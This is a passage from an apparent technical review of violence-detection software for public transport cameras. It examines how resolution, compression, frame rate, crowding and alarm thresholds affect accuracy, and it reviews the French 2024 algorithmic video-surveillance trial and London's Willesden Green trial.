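Chang and colleagues list people who appear small in the frame among the problems Vi-SAFE should solve. In September 2025 they reported that cropping raised its accuracy on RWF-2000 from 77% to 88%, the largest reported gain from cropping among the violence detectors discussed here. In *CUE-Net*, cropping raised accuracy on the same dataset only from 92.0% to 92.5%, a difference of two clips in the 400-clip test set. *FuseMamba-VD* compared eight pairs of networks with and without cropping on four merged datasets, and the gains ranged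 from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

The cropping method may explain part of the difference. Vi-SAFE crops each person separately, while *CUE-Net* and *FuseMamba-VD* crop one rectangle around everyone detected, so a single bystander in a far corner can stretch it to nearly the whole frame. Vi-SAFE also started from a much weaker network, which had more room to improve.

Cropping removes the background as well as enlarging the people, so even the 11-point gain does not isolate the effect of extra pixels. Blanking out the background without enlarging anyone would separate the two effects. Chang and colleagues do not report results by how large people appear in the frame. Grouping the test clips by people's height in pixels and reporting the missed-alarm rate for each group would show whether Vi-SAFE helps with distant people.

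Person detectors are also most likely to miss distant figures. They often work on frames 640 pixels wide, where the person in the example covers about 54 by 16 pixels. Vi-SAFE's person detector found 70% of people in its own test images, and 66% after Chang and colleagues trimmed it to run on cheaper hardware. If the detector misses both people in a fight, the violence classifier never receives them. *CUE-Net* uses the whole frame when it finds fewer than two people, which is safer for distant scenes.

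### Compression and lost data

Compression removes detail without changing the number of pixels. The encoder divides each frame into blocks and stores rounded differences between frames for each block. Coarser rounding saves data but erases faint texture and small movements.

Many cameras have a limited bit rate. At 4 megabits per second, the camera in the example can spend

4,000,000 ÷ (1920 × 1080 × 30) ≈ 0.06 bits per pixel

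When a fight breaks out, more of the picture changes from frame to frame, so the encoder has to round more coarsely to stay within its bitrate limit. Picture quality can therefore drop just as the violence starts. Noise in night footage can also lower quality, because the encoder uses bits to encode it.

Tests on recorded video usually vary the constant rate factor (CRF), a setting from 0 to 51 where higher numbers mean stronger compression. The effect often looks negligible. *HIMMEL* (2026), which presents a model for answering questions about long videos, reports 63.6% accuracy at CRF 18, 63.5% at CRF 23 and 63.2% at CRF 28. For the quarter of questions whose videos had the most scene changes, accuracy fell slightly more, from 63.9% to 62.7%.

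*Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) shows why such averages can mislead. Three video-language models stayed within 1% of their original accuracy up to CRF 38, because newly correct answers offset new errors. But the questions whose outcome changed were nearly four times as likely as the average question to be ones the model had used the video to answer. Models can answer many benchmark questions from the wording alone, and compression cannot affect those answers. A violence detector has only the video, so it may be more sensitive to compression.

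*Task-Oriented Communication for Human Action Understanding via Edge-Cloud Co-Inference* (2026) varied resolution, encoder and compression strength, and found that lower video quality significantly reduced accuracy in recognising human actions. More efficient encoders did not necessarily preserve the motion needed to recognise an action. Compression can also distort optical flow, because the edges of compressed blocks can look like real edges in the scene. *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* (2026) attributed part of its flow network's limited accuracy on older video files to compression, but did not measure this effect.

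Lost data can do more damage than strong compression. Since most frames depend on earlier ones, an error can persist until the next complete frame. If the camera sends a complete frame every two seconds, one lost packet can spoil up to two seconds of video, which is longer than many clips. Some players repeat the last good frame instead, which leaves no motion to detect. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (2026) notes that damage can also make decoding fail altogether, and proposes recognising actions directly from the compressed data.

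Videos that fail to decode can also distort test results. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, 30 of the 50 videos in one category failed to decode at CRF 38, which produced an apparent 48% gain in accuracy until the researchers excluded those videos. In a test of a violence detector, violent clips that fail to decode should count as missed alarms.

Gallo prepared his bus detector for these conditions by adding compression artefacts, moderate blur and skipped frames to the training video. His ablation experiments varied the training footage, the network and the training schedule one at a time, but did not test these alterations separately, so they do not show how much the alterations helped.

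### Frame rate

A high frame rate is useful only if the software uses the extra frames. The 16 frames per clip that Coşkun and colleagues use amount to 3.2 frames per second for a five-second clip, whether the camera records 10 or 60. A punch lasting 0.15 seconds then has a limited chance of appearing in any frame:

chance = 0.15 × 3.2 = 48%

If a clip contains five such punches at unrelated moments, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.52⁵, or 96%. Sparse sampling is therefore much more likely to miss a single blow than a long fight.

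Cao and Yamakawa (2026), in *Effect of Temporal Resolution on Zero-Shot Semantic Understanding of Rapid Human Actions*, tested how frame rate affects the recognition of fast strikes. They filmed three kinds of kendo attack, plus scenes without an attack, at 120 frames per second and removed frames to produce lower rates. A video-language model described every 16 frames, and a language model compared the descriptions to decide which videos showed the same action. The table shows how many of the 12 videos the system classified correctly. Guessing would get about three right.

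| Frames per second | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

Average accuracy was 39% at 10 to 60 frames per second and 57% at 70 to 120. But accuracy fluctuated from one frame rate to the next, and a single video changes it by more than eight percentage points. The higher rates also gave the language model more text. A 2.4-second video produces two descriptions at 10 frames per second and 18 at 120, so the extra descriptions may have helped as much as the finer timing. Cao and Yamakawa call the evidence preliminary.

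For slower or longer events, the benefit of more frames levels off early. In *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026), two models recognised actions in thermal video better at 5 frames per second than at 2, but increasing the rate to 10 added little. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) gave three models between 2 and 64 frames from videos with harmful content. Accuracy rose sharply up to 8 frames and then changed by at most 1.7%. Raising the resolution above a moderate level also made little difference, because the harm lay in how separate parts of the video combined.

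When computing power is limited, adding frames may help more than adding pixels. *Vad-R1* (2025), a model that detects and explains unusual events, performed better with 64 frames than with 16. Doubling the pixels per frame improved performance slightly with 16 frames but reduced it with 32.

### Low resolution as privacy protection

Some researchers reduce resolution on purpose to protect privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* (2016) proposed recording at about 16 by 12 pixels, so that software could recognise activities without anyone recognising the people. If the sensor has so few pixels, no sharp recording exists to steal or misuse.

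In the comparison by Demir and colleagues, this method scored 28.7% on HMDB-51 at 16 by 12 pixels and 32.2% at 32 by 24, while I3D scored 52.6% on 112-pixel video. The later super-resolution system reduced the loss from 24 points to 11 at a similar size. These clips mostly show people filling much of the frame. With the wide view in the earlier example, a 16 by 12 picture has 0.8 pixels per metre at 10 m, so a standing person would be just over one pixel tall. Video of a public space would therefore need a less extreme reduction in resolution.

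*How low can you go?* (2020) examines how to balance privacy and accuracy when detecting and counting people with an omnidirectional camera. Its method detects people in sharp images, then shrinks those images and uses them to train a low-resolution detector. According to the paper, people's sense of privacy should grow with each reduction in resolution, which is plausible but would need a test with the people being filmed.

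If a detector shrinks the whole frame to 224 by 224 pixels, the camera could do this before sending the video, with little or no loss of accuracy. At 10 m from the camera, the picture would be far below the 125 pixels per metre given in the 2014 standard for recognising someone. But a person 1 m from the lens would have about 112 pixels per metre across and 199 down, so passengers beside a bus camera might remain recognisable. The operator would lose the option of cropping, and the recording would be of little use for identifying an attacker.

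Encryption avoids some of these losses. The recordings that Coşkun and colleagues encrypt keep their full quality. *CFE-PPAR* (2026) recognises actions in encrypted video. Without compression, it was as accurate as on ordinary video, while a privacy method that degrades the picture did worse. Accuracy fell noticeably at its strongest compression, 0.40 bits per pixel, and the surveillance stream in the earlier example has only about a sixth as many bits per pixel. Encryption also protects people only while the keys stay secret.

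The 2016 paper suggests a compromise: the camera records at very low resolution and switches to high resolution only when the software detects an emergency. This protects passengers' privacy on ordinary journeys, but if the software misses an attack, the only recording will be too coarse to show who did it.

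## The number of people in view

A platform camera may show two people at midnight and two hundred at rush hour, with the same position and resolution. The extra people hide parts of a fight, add unrelated movement, touch one another harmlessly and give the software more combinations of people to check. A nearly empty vehicle causes different problems, especially for a detector trained on street brawls.

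### How extra people interfere

Occlusion increases with distance as well as with the number of people. If passengers stand one metre apart in a bus aisle, a camera pointed along the aisle has about two people between it and a fight 3 m away, and about eight between it and a fight 9 m away.

Extra people also reduce the fighters' share of the movement in the picture. Two fighters standing 10 m from the 1920-pixel camera in the earlier example cover less than 1% of the frame. If everyone moves equally, the pair account for all the movement when they are alone but only 4% of it in a group of fifty. An installer may also choose a wider lens or a more distant position to fit a large group into the picture, which makes the fighters appear smaller.

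Physical closeness is a weaker sign of violence in a crowd because people often touch harmlessly. Strangers commonly press against each other on a full bus but rarely do on a nearly empty one. In Gallo's 2026 bus trials, false alarms occurred when passengers squeezed together during boarding, held overhead supports or put on jackets.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Among n people there are

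pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose a detector checks every pair of people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a scene with n harmless pairs is 1 − 0.999^n.

| People in view | Pairs | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 71% |

With fifty people in view, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate per pair of people to about 0.0008% to bring the overall chance of a false alarm down to 1%. If the developer did this by raising the alarm threshold, the detector would probably miss many fights.

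Most of the 1,225 pairs are too far apart to touch, so a well-designed detector would skip them. If each person has four others within reach, only 100 pairs remain and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10%. Errors in one scene tend to occur together, because the same shadow or lurch of the bus affects many pairs. False alarms are therefore less frequent than the calculation suggests, but several may occur at once.

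### Scoring the frame, each person or each pair

A detector that scores the whole frame uses the same amount of computation for two people as for fifty, but averaging over the frame can hide a fight in a crowd. Many image networks reduce a 224 by 224 frame to a 7 by 7 grid and then average each filter's output over the 49 cells. If a fight raises the output in one cell by 1, the average rises by only 0.02. That may be enough to detect in an otherwise empty carriage, but in a busy one, ordinary movement in the other 48 cells can change the average by more.

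A detector that follows each person, such as the pushing detector of Aparicio Borjas and colleagues, avoids this dilution. But in a dense group, a tracker can swap two people's identities during a punch, and a pose estimator can attach one person's arm to another's body. The computation required also grows with the number of people, so a system with limited computing power may have to process fewer frames per second when the scene is busiest.

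Judging people in pairs adds cues such as whether two people are approaching each other and whether one recoils after the other moves. But the software has to find both people, and if it finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time. Pair-based detectors also have the false-alarm problem calculated above, and they have no pair to assess when one person attacks a seat or a window.

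*FuseMamba-VD* uses a single crop around everyone. In a full carriage, that crop covers nearly the whole picture, so only separate crops, like those of Chang and colleagues, keep the fighters large.

### The Violent Flows crowd clips

The best-known crowd-violence dataset dates from 2012. Hassner, Itcher and Kliper-Gross, in *Violent Flows*, collected 246 YouTube clips averaging 3.6 seconds, half showing violent crowds and half peaceful ones. They also proposed a whole-frame method that needs little computation. It uses optical flow to estimate the speed of movement, m, at each pixel and marks the pixel when that speed changes sharply between frames:

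mark = 1 if |m(t) − m(t−1)| ≥ θ, otherwise 0

The threshold θ is the average change across the frame. The method averages the marks over the clip, divides the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and counts how often each level of change occurs in each cell. A simple classifier uses these counts to label the clip. Because θ rises when the whole crowd moves abruptly, a scuffle between two people is marked only if it is more abrupt than the movement around it.

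The alternatives included interest-point methods, which describe only places where the picture changes sharply in both space and time, such as where a fist reverses direction. Hassner and colleagues compared their results on crowds with results on ice hockey clips, where fights usually involve only a few people.

| Method | Accuracy on crowds | Accuracy on hockey |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Flows method | 81.3% | 82.9% |
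| Local patterns across the whole frame | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Interest points, described by shape | 57.4% | 87.8–91.7% |
| Interest points, described by motion | 58.5% | 83.5% |

Interest points gave the best results on hockey but were barely better than guessing on crowds, perhaps because a crowd produces so many points of sharp change that those from the violence no longer stand out. But crowd size was confounded with distance and image quality. Hassner and colleagues assumed a distant camera and people in low resolution, and they resized every crowd clip to 320 by 240 pixels. The amount of training data also differed, with about 800 clips in each round for hockey and about 200 for crowds.

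They also tested how quickly the method noticed violence that began partway through a video. According to the published figures, it detected 88% of the outbreaks, more than half of them within a single frame. That is 15 of 17 videos, although the paper gives the total for this test as 21. The benchmark scores only detections and their delay, so a detector already raising a false alarm when the violence began could appear very fast.

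Later methods improved on these results. *Holistic Features For Real-Time Crowd Behaviour Anomaly Detection* (2016) reached 85.5% accuracy, and in 2019 I3D did slightly better on the same crowd scenes with optical flow than with colour. In the 2016 results, crowd density, apparently used alone, classified 63.5% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A detector could therefore gain accuracy on this dataset by learning how tightly packed violent crowds tend to be, which would not help it find a fight on a train that is full every morning.

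The dataset is still in use. *Exploring Personalized Federated Learning Architectures for Violence Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2025) cut the videos into 1,270 pieces for training and testing, but the pieces come from the same 246 clips.

*High-frequency crowd insights for public safety and congestion control* (2019) tested a violence detector on crowds and then on smaller groups. The detector had an AUC of 0.879 on the crowd videos in Violent Flows. On ten other videos that its developers collected from YouTube, it scored all seven fights between individuals or small groups above 0.4, and all three clips of dancing or games at 0.2 or below. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that misses a third of all fights would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. The average delay of ten seconds is also long, since a fight may end sooner.

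### Drone tests with growing groups

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018), a drone experiment, reports accuracy separately for different numbers of violent people. Its 2,000 images show 25 volunteers acting out punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting and strangling, with two to ten people in each image. The software finds each person, locates 14 points on the body and classifies the person from the angles between the limbs.

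| Violent people in the image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 84.0% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that in more crowded images the software overlooked some people or put their joints in the wrong places. The drone's height is another possible reason. It flew at 2, 4, 6 and 8 m, and a larger group is easier to fit into the picture from higher up, where each person covers fewer pixels. The table doesn't separate results by height. It also counts only the violent people, not everyone in view, so it can't show how the number of peaceful bystanders affects accuracy.

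A security system needs to recognise only one attacker to raise an alarm, so lower accuracy per person doesn't necessarily mean more missed attacks. If the percentages applied to each violent person independently, the system would miss a lone attacker 5.9% of the time but miss all five attackers in a group only about 0.01% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, but a group attack could still be easier to detect than a lone attacker. However, each additional bystander gives the software another chance to raise a false alarm.

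Crowding also slowed the system, from 16 images per second with two people to 5 with ten. Computers and pose estimators have improved greatly since 2018, so these speeds and accuracies do not describe a current system.

Software can still estimate the size of a crowd that is too dense for it to pick out individuals. In *Dense Crowds Detection and Surveillance with Drones using Density Maps*, Gonzalez-Trejo and Mercado-Ravell (2020) compared a network that finds each person with one that estimates the density of people across the picture. Both worked well on sparse crowds filmed from near the ground, but the density network worked better with dense crowds and heavy occlusion. Density maps suit overcrowding alerts, which operators have tried in France, but they don't show what anyone in the crowd is doing.

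### Crowded buses and small cabins

According to Gorelik and colleagues, *Abnormal Activity Detection and Classification of Bus Passengers With In-Vehicle Image Sensing* (Lin and Tseng, 2024) used an overhead view in crowded buses to reduce occlusion, although this view introduces the distortion described earlier.

The advantage depends on the camera's height. Wermuth, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *PMOF*, recorded passengers in a small driverless rail vehicle with a fisheye camera only 1.5 m above the floor. Each ride had one to four passengers, most of them seated, but a single standing passenger could block the whole view. The effect of crowding therefore depends on space and camera height as well as the number of people, and four people in a small cabin can hide more from the camera than twenty in a station hall.

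Wermuth and colleagues tested how many people a current detector, YOLO26m, found in this vehicle after different kinds of training. The last column is the square of that result, which estimates how often the detector would find both people in a fight if it found each independently.

| Training footage | People found | Both people found |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 69.8% | 49% |
| The vehicle | 81.0% | 66% |
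| Both, with altered copies of the images | 90.4% | 82% |

Two people grappling overlap each other, so the figures for a fight could be lower. Wermuth and colleagues also used the same five rides to choose the best version of each network and to report the results, which makes the percentages somewhat optimistic. Some volunteers staged fights, but the labels record only posture, such as sitting or lying, and the experiment measures how well the networks find people, not how well they recognise violence.

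The detector trained only on footage from the vehicle found just 21.6% of people in offices. The vehicle footage shows a few people very close to the lens, while office cameras are mounted higher and show people much smaller. This shows that a detector trained on a few large figures does poorly in a room full of small ones. The poor result can't be attributed to size alone, because the setting also changed.

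Gallo varied occupancy more systematically in his full-scale bus simulator. For each of six cameras, he recorded fights and peaceful scenes in simulated day and night, with either fewer than four people in view or at least four. The thesis gives a total of 2,000 clips, but the rows of its occupancy table add up to 1,000.

Many of the passengers were human-sized mannequins, which block the view as people do but don't jostle, hug or step aside when a fight starts. Comparing the two occupancy levels would therefore measure the effect of occlusion fairly well but reveal very little about the effect of harmless contact. Four people is also a low threshold for counting a 12-metre bus as crowded.

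When Gallo trained the X3D network only on public datasets, it missed 16% of the fights in public test clips and 39% of those in simulator clips. By design, half of the simulator clips have fewer than four people in view, although Gallo describes them as full-bus scenes. The viewpoint, lenses and lighting also differed, so it is unknown how much of the increase in missed fights was due to crowding.

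In the real bus, Gallo found that occlusion by other passengers caused both misses and false alarms. The misses often occurred when the fight was more than about 3 m from the camera. A more distant fight covers fewer pixels and has more passengers in front of it, so his trials can't separate the effect of low resolution from that of occlusion. Repeating one staged fight at a fixed distance as live passengers fill the aisle would isolate the effect of occlusion.

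### Two seated passengers, or one vandal

A detector can also fail because there are too few people in view. Street brawls involve wide swings, people running and often a ring of onlookers. A network trained on brawls may rely on those signs, which are absent when two seated passengers struggle over a phone.

The movement is smaller too. In the setup from the earlier punch example, a hand tugging 0.2 m across the view at 3 m from the camera moves 67 pixels, compared with 200 for a full punch. After the software shrinks the frame, the tug covers about 12 pixels, and a seat back may hide most of it. Gallo notes that generic datasets contain too few seated interactions, which is one reason he staged them in the simulator.

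Definitions of violence differ on whether to include a lone passenger smashing a window. Mumtaz and colleagues count damaging and destroying things as violence. VioPeru, a dataset of 280 surveillance videos described in *FuseMamba-VD*, covers incidents involving two or more people, so it excludes lone vandals. Gallo excluded UCF-Crime's vandalism category because it seldom shows close fighting in a crowded interior. He used 417 of the 700 violent clips in Bus Violence as examples of fighting and 180 as examples of no fighting. The violent clips include attacks on the bus's equipment, and if some of those 180 show people kicking it, the network learned to give vandalism a low score. That would suit an operator who wants alarms only for assaults, but one who expects alarms for broken windows needs a detector trained on examples of that damage.

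The bus recordings by Gorelik and colleagues, which show only one or two people on board, also include vandalism and could be used to test such cases.

Existing surveillance datasets are too small to show how the number of people in view affects violence detection. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), which studies close interaction between people, used all 15 test videos in UCF-Crime's abuse, arrest, assault and fighting categories. With so few videos, missing one more raises the missed-alarm rate by nearly seven percentage points, and grouping them by the number of people in view would leave only a handful in each group.

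## What field trials have shown and what errors cost

A bus in service for 16 hours a day records 28,800 two-second clips, nearly all of them peaceful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.37%, its detector would raise

28,800 × 0.0037 ≈ 107 false alarms a day

SlowFast reached about that rate on the Bus Violence clips after training on RWF-2000, and it also missed 83% of the violence. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, checking the alarms from one bus takes 53 minutes of staff time a day. For a fleet of 500 buses, it takes about 444 hours a day, or 56 eight-hour shifts.

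Merging repeated alarms reduces the load on staff. In a 2024 French trial, the Paris transport operator RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same part of a camera's view, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). If false alarms on the bus came in bursts of five, a rule like this would leave about 21 a day. But if each bus had one fight every 100 days, staff would still receive about 2,100 false alarms for every fight.

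The operator can reduce false alarms further by raising the alarm threshold, but the system will then miss more violence. The invented bell curves from the earlier threshold example, with non-violent scores centred on 0 and violent ones on 2.5, show how much more it can miss.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms per bus | Violent clips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | About 3,000 a day | 11% |
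| 2.68 | 0.37% | 107 a day | 57% |
| 4.42 | 0.0005% | 1 a week | 97% |

A 20-second fight fills ten clips, so the detector has ten chances to detect it. At the highest threshold, it misses 97.3% of violent clips. If its errors were independent, it would miss the whole fight about 76% of the time (0.973¹⁰). Clips of the same fight usually share the same bad light or blocked view, so the true figure would be between 76% and 97%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real scores seldom follow a bell curve this far from its centre.

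### Who can check an alarm

The cost of each error depends on who receives the alarm and what that person can do about it.

| Place | Who can check | Cost of a false alarm | After a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station with a control room | Video staff, using several cameras | Half a minute of attention | Passengers or station staff may still call for help |
| Bus with a driver | Remote staff, or the driver once the bus has stopped | A distracted driver or a delayed bus | The driver may hear the fight |
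| Ride-hailing car | Remote staff | A stranger looks into the car, or police stop a peaceful ride | The victim may be alone with the attacker |
| Driverless vehicle | Remote staff | A needless stop | No employee is on board to notice |

A bus driver can't safely watch video while driving, so alarms on buses need a remote checker almost as much as alarms in driverless vehicles do. In a ride-hailing car, the driver may be the victim or the attacker, and an alert on the driver's phone could make the situation worse. Remote checking also reduces passengers' privacy. At the same 0.37% rate, staff would have a reason to look inside a car 67 times in a day if it carried passengers for ten hours.

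In a driverless vehicle, the remote checker has to decide whether to speak to the passengers, open the doors or call the police. Stopping the vehicle immediately may help a victim escape, but if it is between stops, the victim may be shut in with the attacker. If the detector misses the attack, the victim has to reach a phone or an emergency button.

SNCF, the French national railway, left the 2024 software switched off in stations where no security officer could intervene quickly enough. The Comité d'évaluation points out that even a correct alert is useless if someone crosses the tracks and the nearest officer is several minutes away. Fights pose the same problem. A 20-second fight would be over before a 30-second check was finished, so help would often arrive only in time to treat the victim or find the attacker.

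A human check can also fail to stop a false alarm if the cancellation does not reach everyone who received the alert. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a pupil's bag of crisps as a gun. The school system's security staff looked at the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported it to the school's police officer. Armed police came and handcuffed the boy.

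### The French trial of 2024

France ran the trial under a 2023 law written for the Paris Olympics. The law allowed software to analyse live video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, and on the transport serving them. It banned facial recognition and required a person to decide how to respond to every alert. In *Rapport d'information*, a review for the French Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) report that the trial covered about 30 events, 70 places and 800 cameras, and cost about €0.9 million.

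A decree permitted eight event types:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles moving in the wrong direction
- intrusion into a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

The list of events to detect did not include fights. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics.

The table gives the share of alerts that the users judged correct, calculated from the counts published by the Comité d'évaluation.

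| Event | User and period | Alerts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 74% |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
| Overcrowding | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 100% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
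| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 100% |

SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which is hard to reconcile with its other counts. Given its results for objects and overcrowding, reaching 80% would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics, but SNCF counted only 660 across all six events. If the six events include the Olympics, as seems likely, one of the figures must be wrong or based on a different definition of "correct".

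These percentages are not comparable with the false-alarm rates of laboratory tests, because they also depend on how often the event happens. RATP had 1,222 correct intrusion alerts alongside 324 false ones because people often enter forbidden areas. If the software had raised 324 false alerts about something as rare as a fight, and only three correct ones, about 1% of its alerts would have been correct.

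Correct alerts were often of no use. When the software correctly detected a maintenance worker on the tracks, nobody needed to respond. Of RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, staff considered 14 relevant to operations. SNCF's software correctly detected 102 unattended objects during the Games, and 81 of them were cleaning equipment. A violence detector would also raise alerts that needed no response if it reported every play-fight between friends.

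Alerts led to few interventions. The Comité d'évaluation counts one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, six of them for intrusions. One of these alerts led to an official report against a person who had entered a railway tunnel. At RATP, according to the evaluation, staff passed on 62 cases for a further check, and only some ended with a team going to the scene. RATP describes all 62 as operational interventions that resulted directly from alerts.

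The system in Cannes came closest to the overload in the bus example. During the twelve-day film festival, with one municipal police officer on duty per shift, it raised 37,194 alarms. Staff processed 25,639 of them. None required anyone to go to the scene. If the software ran throughout the festival, it raised an alarm about every 28 seconds.

Cannes then raised the alarm threshold to reduce the work. It also improved the settings and chose fixed cameras that were not mounted too high. At later events, officers found the alerts more sensible, though many were still wrong. The only alert that sent police to a scene was for a blunt katana someone had won at a funfair. Since Cannes changed several things at once and published no miss rate, nobody can tell how many real events the higher threshold caused the system to miss.

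### The four changes in the field

All four changes to the image caused trouble in France, though the trial did not measure how much each one contributed.

High cameras were harder to damage or steal, but their distance and angle reduced accuracy. The police software had difficulty counting tightly packed people from above. It also did poorly when cameras were too close to a crowd to show whole bodies. Perspective could make a passenger standing on a platform appear to be on the track, because the passenger's head and chest overlapped the track in the flat picture.

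Weapon alerts in Cannes improved after the city used lower cameras. At the film festival, the software had mistaken an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose for a gun, and had missed police weapons worn close to the body. At the Christmas market, it found soldiers' rifles but still confused bag straps and pushchairs with weapons. Better settings may explain part of the improvement.

Light caused errors by day and by night. The fire detectors raised false alerts for vehicle lights, shop signs, and reflections from roads and fountains at sunrise and sunset. At SNCF, reflections, puddles and lighting accounted for 35 of the 168 false alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics. Users had adjusted the software in fine weather before the Games, and heavy rain at the start forced them to switch off some cameras temporarily.

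The software was designed to work at night with infrared cameras, but the Comité d'évaluation reported that it was much less effective then. This limited one of its most useful functions, detecting intrusions on railway tracks, because most of them happen at night.

The evaluation reports fewer false alerts when the camera was closer to the scene, where people also cover more pixels. Some cameras sent video over 4G, which could be too slow to deliver enough frames per second for the software to work properly. Higher resolution would have made this worse because it requires more data.

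Crowds hid people who had entered a forbidden area. They also made abandoned luggage harder to detect, and detection worked best when the space around a bag was empty. If the owner left and a stranger stood beside the bag, the software treated it as attended because it could not tell the two people apart.

Detecting fallen people gave some of the worst results, which the evaluation calls very clearly unsatisfactory. In the Paris police's preliminary tests, the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size, so the police did not use this function in service. In Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person. It also had trouble telling people who had fallen from people lying down on purpose.

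The more successful functions mostly had to find people and then locate them, count them or tell which way they moved. Detecting a fall also requires judging posture and what has just happened, and detecting a fight requires judging what two people are doing to each other. Good results on intrusion are therefore weak evidence that the same cameras could support violence detection.

### The missing count of missed events

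Users rarely measured how many events the French software missed. Measuring this requires people to watch all the video, or at least a sample, and compare what they find with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation asked users several times to check samples, but only some did, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage events such as intrusions and abandoned bags in working conditions.

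SNCF searched its incident reports and found no events that the software was meant to detect but missed on the cameras and dates concerned. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only reported events and left out places the cameras could not see. For example, when the Gare de Lyon station in Paris had difficulties on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set to detect overcrowding had a suitable view.

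In one small check at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing and canoeing venue, the software detected two police patrols entering a monitored area. The police told the evaluators that no other patrol had been there that day. Detecting both is a good result, but a system that misses 30% of patrols would do the same about half the time.

Some users also set the software to ignore all but extreme events. Several defined overcrowding as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and Cannes received no such alert during its film festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alert during the Olympics. A lack of alerts can mean that nothing happened, the threshold was too high or the software failed, and users cannot tell which from the alert log alone.

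### The dispute over continuing

All four users wanted to keep using the system or make it permanent. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so nobody watches most of the feeds live. RATP told the Comité d'évaluation that its teams learned through the software of dangerous behaviour on the tracks that they would otherwise have missed. SNCF gave the example of a person who crawled under a train on the Eurostar tracks at Gare du Nord, where an accident could have disrupted trains between Paris and London for hours.

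Users also argued that the Olympics were a poor test, because unusually many police were on site and they noticed most problems before the software did. They wanted to try the software on ordinary days, when fewer officers are present. Dumont and de La Gontrie agree and conclude that the results are too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. At the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, a member of the law committee argued that the 2024 trial was too short.

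A large police presence may explain the small number of interventions, but it doesn't explain why the software mistook a bench for abandoned luggage. More time would help only if users also counted missed events, which they could have done in 2024 on a sample of video.

Critics object to both the lack of evidence and the surveillance itself. Amirshahi, Arrighi and other Green members of parliament wrote that no evaluation had convincingly shown the system to be effective. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net argues that this is a strategy of small steps, in which each extension keeps the label "experimental" while making the surveillance more permanent. The official evaluation, however, had concluded that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties.

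The trial's original legal authorization ended on 31 March 2025. The following month, the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because it was unrelated to the transport security bill it was attached to (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Parliament later extended the trial to the end of 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

The government then sought a longer extension of the trial through an article in RIPOST, a wider security bill. In June 2026, the lower house's law committee deleted the article by adopting a Socialist amendment that cited the trial's evaluation (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement N°CL318*). The government responded with an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to restore the article and continue the trial until 31 December 2030. Parliament passed the bill in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according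 to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

Article 50 of the law extends the trial to 2030. It also allows the software to be used around buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, even when no event is taking place. Permission previously lasted one month and was renewable. It can now last three months and be renewed while the threat persists. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net noted that the government had not yet named the buildings or said whether the evaluation committee would continue. Without an independent evaluation, the longer trial could leave the miss rate as uncertain as it was in 2024.

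### Raised arms at Willesden Green

In London's main trial, Transport for London (TfL) used video analysis to try to detect aggression at Willesden Green, an Underground station with few staff, from October 2022 to September 2023. The system used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old, according to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*. It sent alerts to supervisors' computers and tablets.

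TfL wanted an alert for "acts of aggression" but could not detect them. One reason was a lack of training data, and TfL blacked out the others in the published report. It detected raised arms instead, which it described as a common behaviour linked to aggression. Staff who felt threatened and could not reach their radio could also raise their arms to call for help.

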